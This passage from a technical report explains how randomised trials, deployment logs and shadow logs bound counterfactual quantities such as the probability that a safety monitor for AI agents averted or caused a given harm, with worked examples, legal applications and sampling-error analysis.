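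In this version, the experimental results that allow a collapse form a "meager" set, which is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A set is nowhere dense if every region, however small, contains a smaller region with no points of the set.

The result is useful because of its connection to testing. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions. If the hypothesis is false, each test accepts it with at most some fixed probability. If it is true, the probability of accepting it approaches 1 as the sample grows. They show that a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when, for every case that satisfies it, all sufficiently close cases satisfy it too. "The harm rate with the monitor on is below 5%" is verifiable, since if the true rate is 4%, all rates close to 4% also satisfy it. "The harm rate with the monitor on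 is exactly zero" is not, because a rate of one in a billion would produce practically the same logs. Every case in a meager set has cases outside the set arbitrarily close to it, so no experiment can verify that a collapse has occurred.

Any assumption strong enough to support arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from experiments therefore cannot be verified statistically. For example, assuming that the monitor never causes harm would fix PN at 60%, because World A is the only world fitting the log in which that assumption holds. No trial can confirm the assumption, since the other worlds produce the same log, though a trial could refute it by finding more harm with the monitor on than off.

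Recording more detail doesn't remove the difficulty. Ibeling and Icard's proof covers models with any number of further variables that come after the safeguard setting, such as every tool call an agent makes, and assumes the evaluator can run every possible experiment on all of them. Even then, if both harm rates in a randomised trial lie strictly between 0 and 1, some other model matches all of the experimental results but gives a different prevented share.

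An assumption that no data can verify may still be a good one. Ibeling and Icard mention that researchers often justify causal assumptions by background knowledge, and the makers of a monitor have plenty, including the code. If the monitor can block outgoing emails and nothing else, its makers have good reason to believe that it never interrupts a database migration. They should then say that the claim rests on the code as well as the trial.

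### What a causal diagram adds

Knowledge of this kind often takes the form of a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects and a two-headed arrow between any two that share a hidden cause. The assumptions lie mainly in the missing arrows. Computer scientists have developed complete algorithms for deciding whether a claim is identifiable from such a diagram and experimental data.

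Shpitser and Pearl's ID* algorithm takes a diagram and a combination of events under different settings, such as harm with the monitor off and no harm with it on. It assumes that the results of every possible experiment on the diagram's variables are available, and it returns either a formula for computing the combination's probability from those results or FAIL. A related algorithm, IDC*, also takes evidence about what actually happened, which claims like PN require.

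ID* copies the diagram once for each setting the claim mentions, and all the copies share the same background noise. It merges variables that must be equal across copies, then splits the result into parts that share no hidden causes. If one part requires a variable to take two conflicting values, the algorithm fails.

Correa and colleagues do not require data from every experiment. Their algorithm, CTFID, takes a list of the data the analyst has, which may be an ordinary log, a few experiments or a mixture. It is complete, so when it returns FAIL, no formula would work for every model with that diagram.

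A diagram can make a difference for a nested claim, such as the claim that the monitor would still lower the harm rate if agents behaved as they do when unmonitored. Suppose the log classifies the agent's behaviour in each session as careless or careful.

| Setting | Careless sessions | Harm when careless | Harm when careful | Overall harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20% | 42% | 2% | 10% |
| On | 10% | 22% | 2% | 4% |

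Correa and colleagues begin by "unnesting" such a claim. For each kind of behaviour, they take the probability that a session would show that behaviour with the monitor off and would also end in harm with the monitor on and the behaviour held fixed. If the diagram contains no hidden common cause of behaviour and harm, this joint probability is just a product, and the trial supplies both factors:

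0.20 × 0.22 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.06.

So the monitor would lower the harm rate from 10% to 6% even if it didn't change how agents behave. The remaining 2 points of the reduction come from agents being more careful when monitored.

If difficult tasks both make the agent careless and make damage more likely, and nobody recorded the difficulty, then behaviour and harm belong to the same part of the diagram. That part would need the monitor to be on for one and off for the other, so CTFID returns FAIL. Leaving out the hidden cause therefore meant assuming that an agent's behaviour with the monitor off carries no information about whether a given behaviour would end in harm with it on. This is a strong assumption about both settings in the same session. Experiments that randomise more than the overall setting can sometimes replace part of it.

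No causal diagram is enough to identify PN, PS or the prevented share if the safeguard affects harm at all. A session's responses to the two settings depend on the same noise, and a diagram doesn't show how those responses are related. Worlds A and B, for example, have the same diagram, with a single arrow from the monitor to harm.

### Do decisions need the joint distribution?

Some statisticians respond that decision-makers can do without such claims. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) defend ordinary decision theory, which chooses the option with the better expected outcome and doesn't consider what would have happened under the other. On this view, a company should switch the monitor on because 10,000 future sessions would then produce about 400 harms instead of 1,000. This is true in both World A and World B, so the company doesn't need to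 know which one it is in.

Their target is a proposal by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who argue that a doctor should weigh the probability that a treatment benefits the patient against the probability that it harms them, rather than look only at the average effect. For the monitor, these probabilities are p and i. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to cause real harm if doctors adopt it. (Dawid also has a deeper objection, that claims about unrealised outcomes lack factual content.)

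Whether the two approaches recommend different actions depends on how much worse it is to inflict a harm than to fail to prevent one. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) examines the dispute with a rule that has a harm-aversion coefficient, λ. In terms of the monitor, the rule comes to switching it on if

p − i > λ × i.

With λ = 0, this is the standard rule, which depends only on the average effect. With λ = 2, an induced harm counts three times as much as a prevented one. The left side is then 6 points in every world that fits the log, while the right side is 0 in World A and 8 points in World B. The company should therefore switch the monitor on in World A and leave it off in World B, but it can't tell from the trial which world it is in.

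The trial may still be enough to justify switching the monitor on. Induced harms can't exceed 4% of sessions, because that is the whole harm rate with the monitor on. Dividing the average effect by this maximum, as the same paper does for medical treatments, gives the largest harm aversion (the extra weight given to an induced harm) at which the monitor is still justified. The result is 6/4 = 1.5, so a company that counts an induced harm as up to two and a half times as bad as a harm it failed to prevent can switch the monitor on without knowing more about the response types.

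A stronger aversion to causing harm can lead a company to accept more harm overall. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) object that if the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the counterfactual rule. In World B, the rule with λ = 2 leaves the monitor off, which results in 600 more harms per 10,000 sessions. Supporters of the rule can reply that the 400 people whom the monitor would harm have a complaint against the company that the 1,000 whom it would save do not. That is an ethical position, which causal inference cannot establish. Sarvet and Stensrud similarly call the choice of what to value and how to decide highly subjective.

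The critics also object to treating inaction as the default. Medicine has a conventional default, which is to withhold treatment, though they dispute that too. For a monitor, it is unclear what the default would be. If the product currently runs without one, adding World B's monitor would induce harm in 4% of sessions, and under the rule with λ = 2 it should stay off. If the product has always had the monitor, switching it off would induce harm in 10% of sessions and prevent it in 4%, so under the same rule it should stay on. The recommendation therefore depends on whether the company already had the monitor, even when its effects and the aversion to harm are the same.

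Mueller and Pearl defended their approach with an example in which, they argued, only counterfactual analysis would reveal that a treatment is harmful. Sarvet and Stensrud replied in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that the comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis had used the available non-experimental data.

In a variation on the running example, users of the live product choose whether to run the monitor, and the sessions are otherwise like those in the trial. Users turn it on in 80% of sessions, and 1.25% of those end in harm. They leave it off in the other 20%, and 2% of those end in harm. The sessions with the monitor on therefore contribute 1 percentage point to the overall harm rate. The trial shows that the overall rate would be 4% if the monitor were on in every session, so the sessions in which users now leave it off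 would have to contribute the other 3 points. With the monitor on, 15% of those sessions would end in harm, compared with 2% now.

A counterfactual analyst concludes that the monitor would cause harm in at least 2.6% of all sessions, which rules out World A. An analyst who uses only average effects, calculated separately for each choice users make, also finds that the monitor is bad for this group. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, the two kinds of analysis always agree on whether the data reveal harm.

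This is a strong result, but it doesn't end the dispute. With the trial alone, both analyses find no harm in the running example, although 4% of sessions may be worse off. People can agree on what the data show and still disagree about how to act on harms the data might miss. Only a decision-maker who gives induced harms extra weight has reason to consider those missed harms. For everyone else, average effects within recognisable groups are enough, because a company can't treat sessions differently if it can't tell them apart.

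### Defining harm by comparison

Mueller and Pearl's proposal is part of a wider effort to define harm counterfactually. So far in this report, "harm" has meant a bad event, such as a deleted database. In the counterfactual sense, an action harms someone if they end up worse off than they would have been otherwise. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson formally defined this idea in 2022 by comparing the outcome of an action with what would have followed a default action.

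By this definition, World A's monitor harms nobody and World B's harms people in 4% of sessions, even though bad events are equally common in both. A company choosing between two such monitors might well prefer the one that harms nobody, but a trial would show bad events in 4% of sessions for each. So a developer that promises its safeguard "does no harm" in this sense is making a third-layer claim, which an evaluation that reports only harm rates can't support.

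The simple comparison gives odd results when something else would have caused the same damage. Suppose an agent deletes a database a minute before a faulty script would have deleted it. The owner is no worse off than without the agent, so by the simple definition the agent did no harm. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, also in 2022, proposed a definition that can avoid this conclusion. They compare the outcome with a default level of wellbeing and ask whether the action actually caused the shortfall, using an account of causation designed for cases with a backup cause. Applying their definition requires knowing even more than the two potential outcomes, because it depends on how the harm came about.

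An agent might also have expectations about the harm its actions will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses the causal hierarchy theorem to study what observers can learn about these expectations. The paper models an agent as choosing the action that is best according to its internal model of the world, and assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its familiar environment.

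Bellot and colleagues give an example in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and then meets patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two different internal models of the AI fit everything observed before that drug was introduced. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI would choose the second treatment under one model and the first under the other, and its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can't determine from behaviour alone how harmful an agent believes its decisions to be, though observers can sometimes narrow down what it will do.

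### Release decisions and past harms

A release decision concerns future sessions, so the harm rates from a randomised evaluation are usually enough. Knowing the response types could still save a company work. In World A, its engineers should improve the detector, which misses four in ten damaging commands. In World B, the detector is perfect, and they should change how the monitor halts a task. If they don't know which world they are in, they can build both changes and run a trial of each.

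Claims about past harms are different because they can't be replaced with claims that a future trial could test. Suppose a customer loses data in a session with the monitor on and blames the company that made the monitor. The monitor caused none of these losses in World A and all of them in World B, and the worlds in between cover every other proportion. A court therefore can't learn anything from the trial about the probability that the monitor caused the customer's loss.

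A customer who lost data with the monitor off has a stronger case. This customer can argue that the company should have switched it on, since the monitor would have prevented 60% of such losses in World A and 100% in World B. If the claim only has to be more likely than not, it succeeds in both worlds, provided that nothing else about the session distinguishes it from the others in the trial. To say how likely the claim is, rather than just that its probability exceeds one half, an investigator has to find out more about how the monitor works.

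## How far can trials and deployment logs narrow the answer?

In the running example, the monitor prevents harm in at least 6% and at most 10% of sessions, because every mix of response types that fits the harm rates lies between Worlds A and B. These limits are called bounds, and they mark the smallest range of values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Other records can narrow the range, occasionally to a single value.

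### Bounds from a trial alone

Tian and Pearl calculate bounds by linear programming, a method for finding the largest and smallest values of a quantity when the unknowns must satisfy certain linear equations and can't be negative. Here the unknowns are the shares of the response types, and for a trial the problem is small enough to solve by hand. Write h₀ for the harm rate with the safeguard off and h₁ for the rate with it on. Then

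p + e = h₀, i + e = h₁, p + i + e + n = 1.

Choosing a value for the prevented share p fixes the other three:

e = h₀ − p, i = p − (h₀ − h₁), n = 1 − h₁ − p.

None of the four shares can be negative, and each of these conditions puts one limit on p:

max(0, h₀ − h₁) ≤ p ≤ min(h₀, 1 − h₁).

The safeguard must prevent harm in at least as many sessions as the net reduction in harmful sessions. It can't prevent harm in more sessions than would be harmful without it, or in more than are safe with it.

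Because the coin gives both groups the same mix of types, PN is p/h₀ and PS is p/(1 − h₁).

| Quantity | In the running example | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented share | p | 6% to 10% |
| PN | p / 0.10 | 0.60 to 1 |
| PS | p / 0.96 | 0.063 to 0.104 |
| Share of the harms with the monitor on that would have occurred anyway | (0.10 − p) / 0.04 | 0 to 1 |

The last row concerns the customer who lost data with the monitor on. A better analysis of the same trial cannot narrow any of these ranges, because each value in them results from some mix of types.

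Some safeguards have more than two settings. Suppose the monitor can be off, warn a human or block the action, and someone claims that certain sessions would end in severe damage with it off, minor damage with a warning and no damage with a block. With n settings and n outcomes, the general linear programme has nⁿ × n unknowns, which is 8 for two settings, 81 for three and 1,024 for four. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove formulas that give the exact limits without solving the programme. If the claim links k settings, the limits from a trial alone depend on how often the claimed outcome occurs under each setting. The lower limit is the sum of those k rates minus (k − 1), or zero if that is negative, and the upper limit is the smallest of the rates.

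If 10% of sessions end in severe damage with the monitor off, 20% end in minor damage with a warning, and 96% end without damage with a block, then at most 10% of sessions would have all three outcomes, each under its own setting. There may be no such sessions, because the rates sum to 1.26 and only a sum above 2 would guarantee any. Adding another setting to a claim can lower these limits but can't raise them.

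### The but-for test and relative risk

In many civil cases, a claimant has to satisfy the but-for test on the balance of probabilities, which means the probability that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct must be above one half. If the conduct is leaving a safeguard off, that probability is the probability of necessity (PN). *Causality and Association* (2007), which compares statistical and legal approaches, describes how Australian courts also use the test to rule out acts that were irrelevant to the claimant's harm.

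Courts often have only epidemiological evidence about groups, which usually comes as a relative risk. For a safeguard, the relative risk (RR) is the harm rate with it off divided by the harm rate with it on. Dividing the lower limit on the prevented share by h₀ gives

PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR.

The running example has a relative risk of 2.5, so PN is at least 0.6. Any relative risk above 2 puts PN above one half, if the comparison between the groups is fair.

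A relative risk below 2 doesn't show that PN is below one half. If another monitor lowers the harm rate from 7% to 4%, the relative risk is 1.75, but PN could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1, so these rates neither prove nor disprove the customer's claim.

Some courts have nevertheless treated a relative risk of 2 as a minimum. In *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare*, a 2001 breast implant case included in Schachtman Law's list of American rulings, *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, the court excluded an expert's opinion on causation and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk greater than 2. *Causality and Association* cites equal authority for the view that this is not a strict requirement. The bounds support that view, since a claim with a relative risk of 1.75 may well be true and other evidence could establish it. In *The Probability of Causation*,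 Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) express sympathy for a judge who has to decide on the balance of probabilities when the best available conclusion is that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

The PNs of different causes can add up to more than 1, so PN also can't be read as a share of the blame. Dawid and colleagues describe a man with lung cancer who smoked for 20 years and lived beside a busy, polluted road. Both the smoking and the pollution may have been necessary for his cancer. Similarly, an incident report could, without contradiction, give an 80% probability that a monitor would have saved a database and a 90% probability that separating the database from the test environment would have.

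### Adding a deployment log

The range of 0.60 to 1 applies to harms in the trial, where a coin flip determined the setting. In live use, people choose the setting, often according to how risky a session looks. Tian and Pearl show that in such cases a trial and a deployment log can together put limits on PN, but neither does so alone.

Suppose the company also has a log of live sessions of the same kind as those in the trial. Operators left the monitor off in 20% of the logged sessions. Across the whole log, 6% of sessions had the monitor off and ended in harm, and 4% had it on and ended in harm.

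The trial shows that 4% of all sessions would end in harm if the monitor were always on. Harmful sessions that did have it on already make up the full 4%, so none of the sessions that had it off would have ended in harm with it on. The monitor would therefore have averted every harm that occurred without it, which means PN is exactly 1.

The full solution, as shares of all live sessions, is:

| Response type | Monitor off | Monitor on |
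|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by the safeguard | 6% | 0% to 4% |
| Harm induced by the safeguard | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| Harm either way | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| Safe either way | 14% | 72% to 76% |

The log completely determines the left column but not the right. The prevented share could therefore still be anywhere from 6% to 10%, and a harm that occurred with the monitor on may or may not have occurred with it off. PS is now between 0 and 0.053.

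The combined data also show that the operators used the monitor in the wrong sessions. If the monitor were off everywhere, 10% of sessions would end in harm. The sessions where operators left it off account for 6 of those 10 percentage points. The sessions where they used it would account for the other 4, the same as they did with the monitor on. The monitor therefore had no net effect in the sessions where operators used it, but it would have prevented every harm in the sessions where they left it off.

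Tian and Pearl's general formulas come from the linear programme with all eight unknowns. In the table below, h₀ and h₁ come from the trial, and every P(...) term comes from the log.

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented share | the largest of 0, h₀ − h₁, P(harm) − h₁ and h₀ − P(harm) | the smallest of h₀, 1 − h₁, P(off, harm) + P(on, safe) and h₀ − h₁ + P(off, safe) + P(on, harm) |
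| PN | (P(harm) − h₁) / P(off, harm), or 0 if negative | (1 − h₁ − P(on, safe)) / P(off, harm), or 1 if greater |
| PS | (h₀ − P(harm)) / P(on, safe), or 0 if negative | (h₀ − P(off, harm)) / P(on, safe), or 1 if greater |

The lower limit on PN generalises the argument about the 4 points. If the safeguard were on in every session, the harm rate would be h₁, and the sessions that actually had it off would contribute h₁ − P(on, harm) of that. PN is lowest if all of those harms fall in the off sessions that did end in harm. The safeguard would then have averted harm in the rest of those sessions, which make up P(off, harm) + P(on, harm) − h₁, or P(harm) − h₁, of all sessions. Here that is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, and dividing by P(off, harm) = 0.06 gives a lower limit of 1.

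As Shu and Li explain, logs add to a trial only if they are biased, meaning that the choice of setting depends on the response type. The people who chose the settings have then sorted the sessions in a way that the trial didn't, and comparing the two sources gives some information about how they did so. If a coin had instead left the monitor off in 20% of live sessions, 2% of all sessions would have ended in harm with the monitor off and 3.2% with it on. The formula would then give (0.052 − 0.04) / 0.02 = 0.6, the same lower limit as before.

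Even a biased log may not narrow the range for the quantity of interest. In an earlier example, the company monitored the riskiest 20% of sessions, and 12% of those and 5% of the rest ended in harm. Combining that log with the trial leaves PN unchanged, between 0.60 and 1. But PS rises to between 0.20 and 0.34, so at least a fifth of the safe monitored sessions would have ended in harm without the monitor. The trial alone put PS at no more than 0.104, because its monitored sessions were of average risk.

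Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show why combining trial and observational data matters. In the trial, 1.6% of patients given the drug die, compared with 1.4% of those not given it. The relative risk is 1.14, so a court with a threshold of 2 would dismiss the claim. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, half take the drug, and 0.2% of users die, compared with 2.8% of non-users. The combined data give a PN of 1, which means every user who died would have survived without the drug. The reason is that terminally ill patients, who would have died anyway, avoid the drug.

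In the same example, a patient who has survived without the drug wonders whether to start taking it. The patient's risk of death from the drug is PS, which is between 0.2% and 3.1% according to the combined data, rather than the 0.2% seen among users or the 1.6% seen in the trial. An engineer faces a similar question when a nightly job has always run safely with the monitor on and someone suggests switching it off. PS answers that question if the job responds the same way every night. Tian and Pearl think it is reasonable to assume such constancy for a patient's physical traits but less so for economic systems, where conditions fluctuate. An agent whose outputs are partly random may be closer to the economic case.

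The formulas can also be used to check the data. If the monitor were on in every session, only 4% of sessions would end in harm, so sessions with the monitor on and a harmful outcome can make up at most 4% of the log. If they made up 5%, no mix of types could fit and, sampling error aside, the trial and the log would have to describe different kinds of session. The example with a PN of 1 is exactly at the limit of what is possible.

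### Adding shadow logs

Shadow logging can narrow the range without any live sessions. In the running example, the detector flags 12% of sessions. Of those, 60% end in harm with the monitor off and 10% with it on. Among unflagged sessions, 3.2% end in harm whether the monitor is on or off.

If the safeguard changes nothing in sessions where its detector doesn't fire, unflagged sessions can't be of the prevented or induced type, and the whole range comes from the flagged ones. The trial formula puts the prevented share of flagged sessions between 50% and 60%. Flagged sessions make up 12% of the total, so the prevented share of all sessions is between 6% and 7.2%.

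| Quantity | Trial alone | With shadow logs |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented share | 6% to 10% | 6% to 7.2% |
| Induced share | 0% to 4% | 0% to 1.2% |
| PN | 0.60 to 1 | 0.60 to 0.72 |
| PS | 0.063 to 0.104 | 0.063 to 0.075 |
| Share of the harms with the monitor on that would have occurred anyway | 0 to 1 | 0.70 to 1 |

The last row improves most. Of the 200 harms with the monitor on, 140 followed sessions that the detector never flagged. Under the assumption, those 140 would have happened without the monitor, which rules out World B, where the monitor induced all 200.

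An investigator who knows whether a particular session was flagged can say more, because the averages in the table combine very different cases.

| Session that ended in harm | Number | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor off, flagged | 360 | The monitor would have averted it with a probability of 0.83 to 1 |
| Monitor off, unflagged | 140 | The monitor would not have averted it |
| Monitor on, flagged | 60 | It would have occurred anyway with a probability of 0 to 1 |
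| Monitor on, unflagged | 140 | It would have occurred anyway |

With the trial alone, any customer who lost data with the monitor off could argue that the monitor would probably have prevented the loss. With the shadow log, 360 of these 500 customers have a much stronger case, and the other 140 have none. For a customer who had the monitor on and a flagged session, it remains completely uncertain whether the monitor made a difference.

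All of the narrowing comes from the assumption about unflagged sessions. Without it, calculating the bounds separately for flagged and unflagged sessions and adding them still gives a prevented share of anywhere from 6% to 10%, because the monitor could prevent 140 harms in unflagged sessions and cause 140 others. The equal harm rates of 3.2% fit the assumption but can't prove it. The monitor's code could support it, unless monitoring changes how agents behave throughout.

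### Covariates and mechanisms

Extra information about a session includes the flag, the type of task, the tools available to the agent and the length of the prompt. Statisticians call such characteristics covariates if they are fixed before the safeguard acts.

Dawid and colleagues work through a trial with two equally large groups of patients. In the first group, 12% recover with the treatment and 24% without it. In the second, 60% recover with it and 12% without it. Overall, 36% recover with the treatment and 18% without it, so the probability that it caused a given treated patient's recovery is between 0.5 and 1. If the patient is known to be in the second group, the range is 0.8 to 1. If the patient is known to be in the first, it is 0 to 1. Even if the patient's group is unknown, the group recovery rates narrow the overall range to between 0.67 and 1.

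The range for the unknown patient narrows because the treatment has opposite effects in the two groups, which the overall rates don't show. The same could happen with a monitor. Suppose the agent migrates data in 5% of sessions, and 4% of those migrations end in harm with the monitor off but 24% with it on. The monitor then induces harm in at least 20% of migrations, or 1% of all sessions. Since the share of all sessions in which it prevents harm is 6 percentage points higher than the share in which it induces harm, it must prevent harm in at least 7% of sessions. PN is therefore at least 0.70, which rules out World A.

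If the monitor lowers the harm rate in every group, dividing sessions into groups doesn't raise the lower limit. The upper limit falls only if, in some group, the harm rate without the monitor exceeds the share of sessions that are safe with it. This seldom happens when harms are rare.

Data on how a treatment works can lower the upper limit. Dawid and colleagues consider an aspirin trial in which 30% of patients recover with aspirin and 12% without, so the probability that aspirin caused a treated patient's recovery is between 0.60 and 1, as in the running example. They then suppose that aspirin works entirely by changing one intermediate condition. It raises the frequency of that condition from 2.5% to 25%, and 90% of people with the condition recover, compared with 10% of those without it. If no hidden cause affects both the condition and recovery, the range shrinks to 0.60 to 0.76. Aspirin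 can cause a recovery only in someone whose condition it changes, and it changes too few people's condition to account for all the recoveries.

Recording an intermediate step lowers the upper limit in some cases but not in others. When Dawid and colleagues also allow the treatment to work in ways that bypass that step, the extra data lower the limit from 1 to 0.81 in one example. In another, the formula that uses the intermediate step gives 0.95, which is higher than the 0.88 from the simpler formula. For a monitor, the intermediate step might be whether the agent executed a dangerous command, which most agent logs would record.

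*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) proposes adding whatever is known about the causal structure, even if incomplete, as further constraints on the optimisation, so an analyst does not have to derive a new formula for each kind of knowledge. The assumption about shadow logs is a simple example because it sets two of the unknowns for unflagged sessions to zero.

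### What a trial with no average effect leaves open

A trial can find no average effect without ruling out effects on individuals. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of novices with model access completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The trial formula also works for successes, with model access as the cause. If we take the observed rates as the true rates for now, the formula puts the share of participants who would succeed with the model and fail without it between 0 and 5.2%.

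At the upper limit, the 5.2% who succeed with the model would all have failed without it, and another 6.6% would succeed only without it. It is possible that the model would make that second group fail, since Hong and colleagues report that models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. At the lower limit, the model enables no one to succeed, 5.2% succeed with or without it, and 1.4% succeed only without it.

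The range is wider when success is more common. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with the model and 55.3% without it. Therefore, between 13.5% and 44.7% of participants would succeed only with the model, and up to 31.2% only without it.

Data on people's own choices can sometimes show that individual effects exist. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) describes a hypothetical educational programme that has no average effect but benefits between 12% and 23% of students. A trial with equal pass rates could not establish the 12% alone. But suppose 40% of students pass if everyone takes the programme, 40% pass if no one does, and 52% pass when students choose for themselves. Then at least 12% of students pass only with the programme and at least 12% only without it. If the programme made no difference to anyone, letting students choose couldn't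 have raised the pass rate.

### Sampling error

The limits so far assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, each limit is an estimate. If the running example's rates came from 10,000 real sessions, the 95% interval would be about 5% to 7% for the lower limit on the prevented share and about 9.2% to 10.8% for the upper limit.

The interval for the lower limit on PN would run from about 0.53 to 0.66, so the monitor would still probably have averted a given harm. With 1,000 sessions and the same rates, the interval would widen to about 0.34 to 0.76, and a court could no longer draw that conclusion from the trial.

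Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculate how much data such limits require when a trial is combined with a log. In the worst case, estimating the limits on the prevented share to within a margin ε with 95% confidence takes

1.25 × (1.96/ε)²

entries of each kind. For a margin of 0.05, that is 1,921 trial sessions and as many logged ones, about 31% of the number that earlier work recommended. In their simulations, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 of each.

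A margin of 0.05 would be useless in the running example, where the whole range is only 0.04 wide. A margin of 0.01 takes about 48,000 entries of each kind in the worst case, when rates are near one half. Rates as low as 10% and 4% can be estimated with fewer entries, so the 10,000 trial sessions in the running example are enough for a margin of about 0.01.

Each limit is the largest or smallest of several quantities, and Cheng and colleagues also warn that if two of them are equal, the usual bell curve no longer describes the error. The standard bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, fails too. Such a tie occurs in a trial of a safeguard with no average effect, because the lower limit on the prevented share is the larger of zero and a difference that is also zero. Chance differences in one direction raise the estimated limit, while those in the other leave it at zero,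 so the estimate is too high on average.

The PN of exactly 1 from the combined data is also sensitive to sampling error. With 5,000 monitored sessions in the trial, the 95% interval for h₁ runs from about 3.5% to 4.5%. If the true rate is 4.5%, PN could be as low as 0.92, even if the live log is large enough to make its own error negligible. If the trial gave 3.5%, the formula would return a lower limit of 1.08, which is impossible and would show only that the estimates are inconsistent.

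In the biology trial, four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 12.8%. The share of novices who succeed only because of the model could therefore be more than twice the 5.2% calculated from the observed rates.

Splitting the data by covariates makes the shortage worse. Wang and Li (2025), in *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, use an earlier recommendation of about 1,300 trial entries and 1,300 observational entries for each subgroup. Their simulation has 15 yes-or-no covariates and therefore 32,768 subgroups. Even with 50 million entries of each kind, only about 2,000 subgroups had enough. They trained a neural network on those subgroups and used it to predict the limits on the prevented share for the rest, with an average error of 0.02 to 0.025. That error is small for subgroups with so little data, but it is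 more than half the width of the range in the running example.

### Harms too rare to appear

The most serious harms may never occur in a trial. If neither group of 5,000 sessions contains one, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate with the monitor off is below about 0.06%. The monitor can't prevent harm in a larger share of sessions than that, but in a product with a million sessions a year, it could still prevent up to about 600 harms annually.

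When the trial records no harms, PN could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because there are no harms from which to estimate the share the monitor would have averted. If harm occurred once in 10,000 sessions with or without the monitor, the trial would have a 37% chance of recording none, and PN could be zero. If the monitor averted all of those harms, that chance would be 61%, and PN would be 1. These chances are close enough that a trial with no harms is only weak evidence of whether the monitor works. Cheng and colleagues' error formula for PN likewise requires the probability of harm with the safeguard off to be above zero.

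The precision of a PN estimate depends mainly on the number of harms, not the number of sessions. If the true harm rates were 10 per million sessions with the monitor off and 4 per million with it on, the relative risk would be 2.5, as in the running example. But the company would need 50 million sessions in each group to expect 500 harms with the monitor off and 200 with it on.

Even with a large deployment log, the lower limit on PN can be zero. Suppose 10 million live sessions include 100 harms, all with the monitor off, for a harm rate of 0.001%. The lower limit depends on P(harm) − h₁. The trial shows only that h₁ is below about 0.06%, which is 60 times the live rate, so the lower limit is zero.

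Shadow logs can still help with some of these harms. If the detector did not fire in a session that ended in disaster, a monitor that acts only when the detector fires would not have prevented it. This conclusion holds even if no harms occurred in the trial. If the detector did fire, evaluators still have to establish what the agent would have done after the block. They can study that with test tasks dangerous enough to produce many harms, but the resulting bounds on PN apply only to those tasks.

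## Which assumptions turn a range into a single number, and do safeguards satisfy them?

In the running example, the trial is consistent with any share of induced harms from 0% to 4%, and each share implies a different PN between 0.60 and 1. To get a single number, analysts must assume how a session's two outcomes are related. They use several such assumptions, which give different values of PN for the same trial.

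### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that the safeguard never induces a harm that would not have occurred without it. The induced share i is then zero, and the trial's two harm rates determine the rest:

p = h₀ − h₁ = 0.06

PN = (h₀ − h₁) / h₀ = 0.60

PS = (h₀ − h₁) / (1 − h₁) = 0.063

Epidemiologists often call the expression for the probability of necessity (PN) the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl consider that label a misnomer, because the expression measures attribution only if the groups are comparable and monotonicity holds.

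If operators chose the setting in live use, a trial and a log together still give exact values for PN and PS under monotonicity. These values equal the lower limits that the two sources set without the assumption. In the earlier example of a company that monitored the riskiest 20% of its live sessions, they are 0.60 for PN and 0.20 for PS.

With data from a trial alone, too, the true value under monotonicity is the lower limit of the range. A developer can therefore claim, without assuming monotonicity, that the monitor would have averted at least 60% of the harms that occurred without it. Monotonicity adds an upper limit equal to the lower one, and it also implies that the monitor caused none of the harms that occurred with it on. In a dispute with a customer who lost data while the monitor was running, a developer who assumes monotonicity is therefore assuming that the monitor didn't cause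 the loss, which is the point in dispute.

Even a small violation of the assumption changes PN. If the monitor causes harm in 1% of sessions, PN rises to 0.70, and the monitor causes a quarter of the harms that occur while it is on.

### Do safeguards induce harm?

Whether safeguards satisfy these assumptions depends partly on how evaluators define harm. A filter that only withholds answers can hardly cause harm if harm means that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but it can if harm includes what happens to the user afterwards, for example when a person in distress is refused an answer and turns to a worse source.

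Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, describe a related mechanism. A person in distress confides in a chatbot and comes to rely on it. A safety rule then cuts the conversation off with a scripted referral, and the person feels rejected and becomes less willing to seek help. Ni and Yang compare this to psychotherapy, where ending treatment without a transition counts as abandonment. Their main illustration is an anonymous social media post by a user whose chatbot suddenly switched to a safety warning, and they acknowledge that empirical evidence will take time to accumulate. The post shows that the switch upset the user, but not that the user would have been safer if the conversation had continued.

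Warnings might backfire in a different way, by making people overconfident. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. This is weak evidence, because the disclaimer's placement had no significant effect on how much influence participants reported, and they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer.

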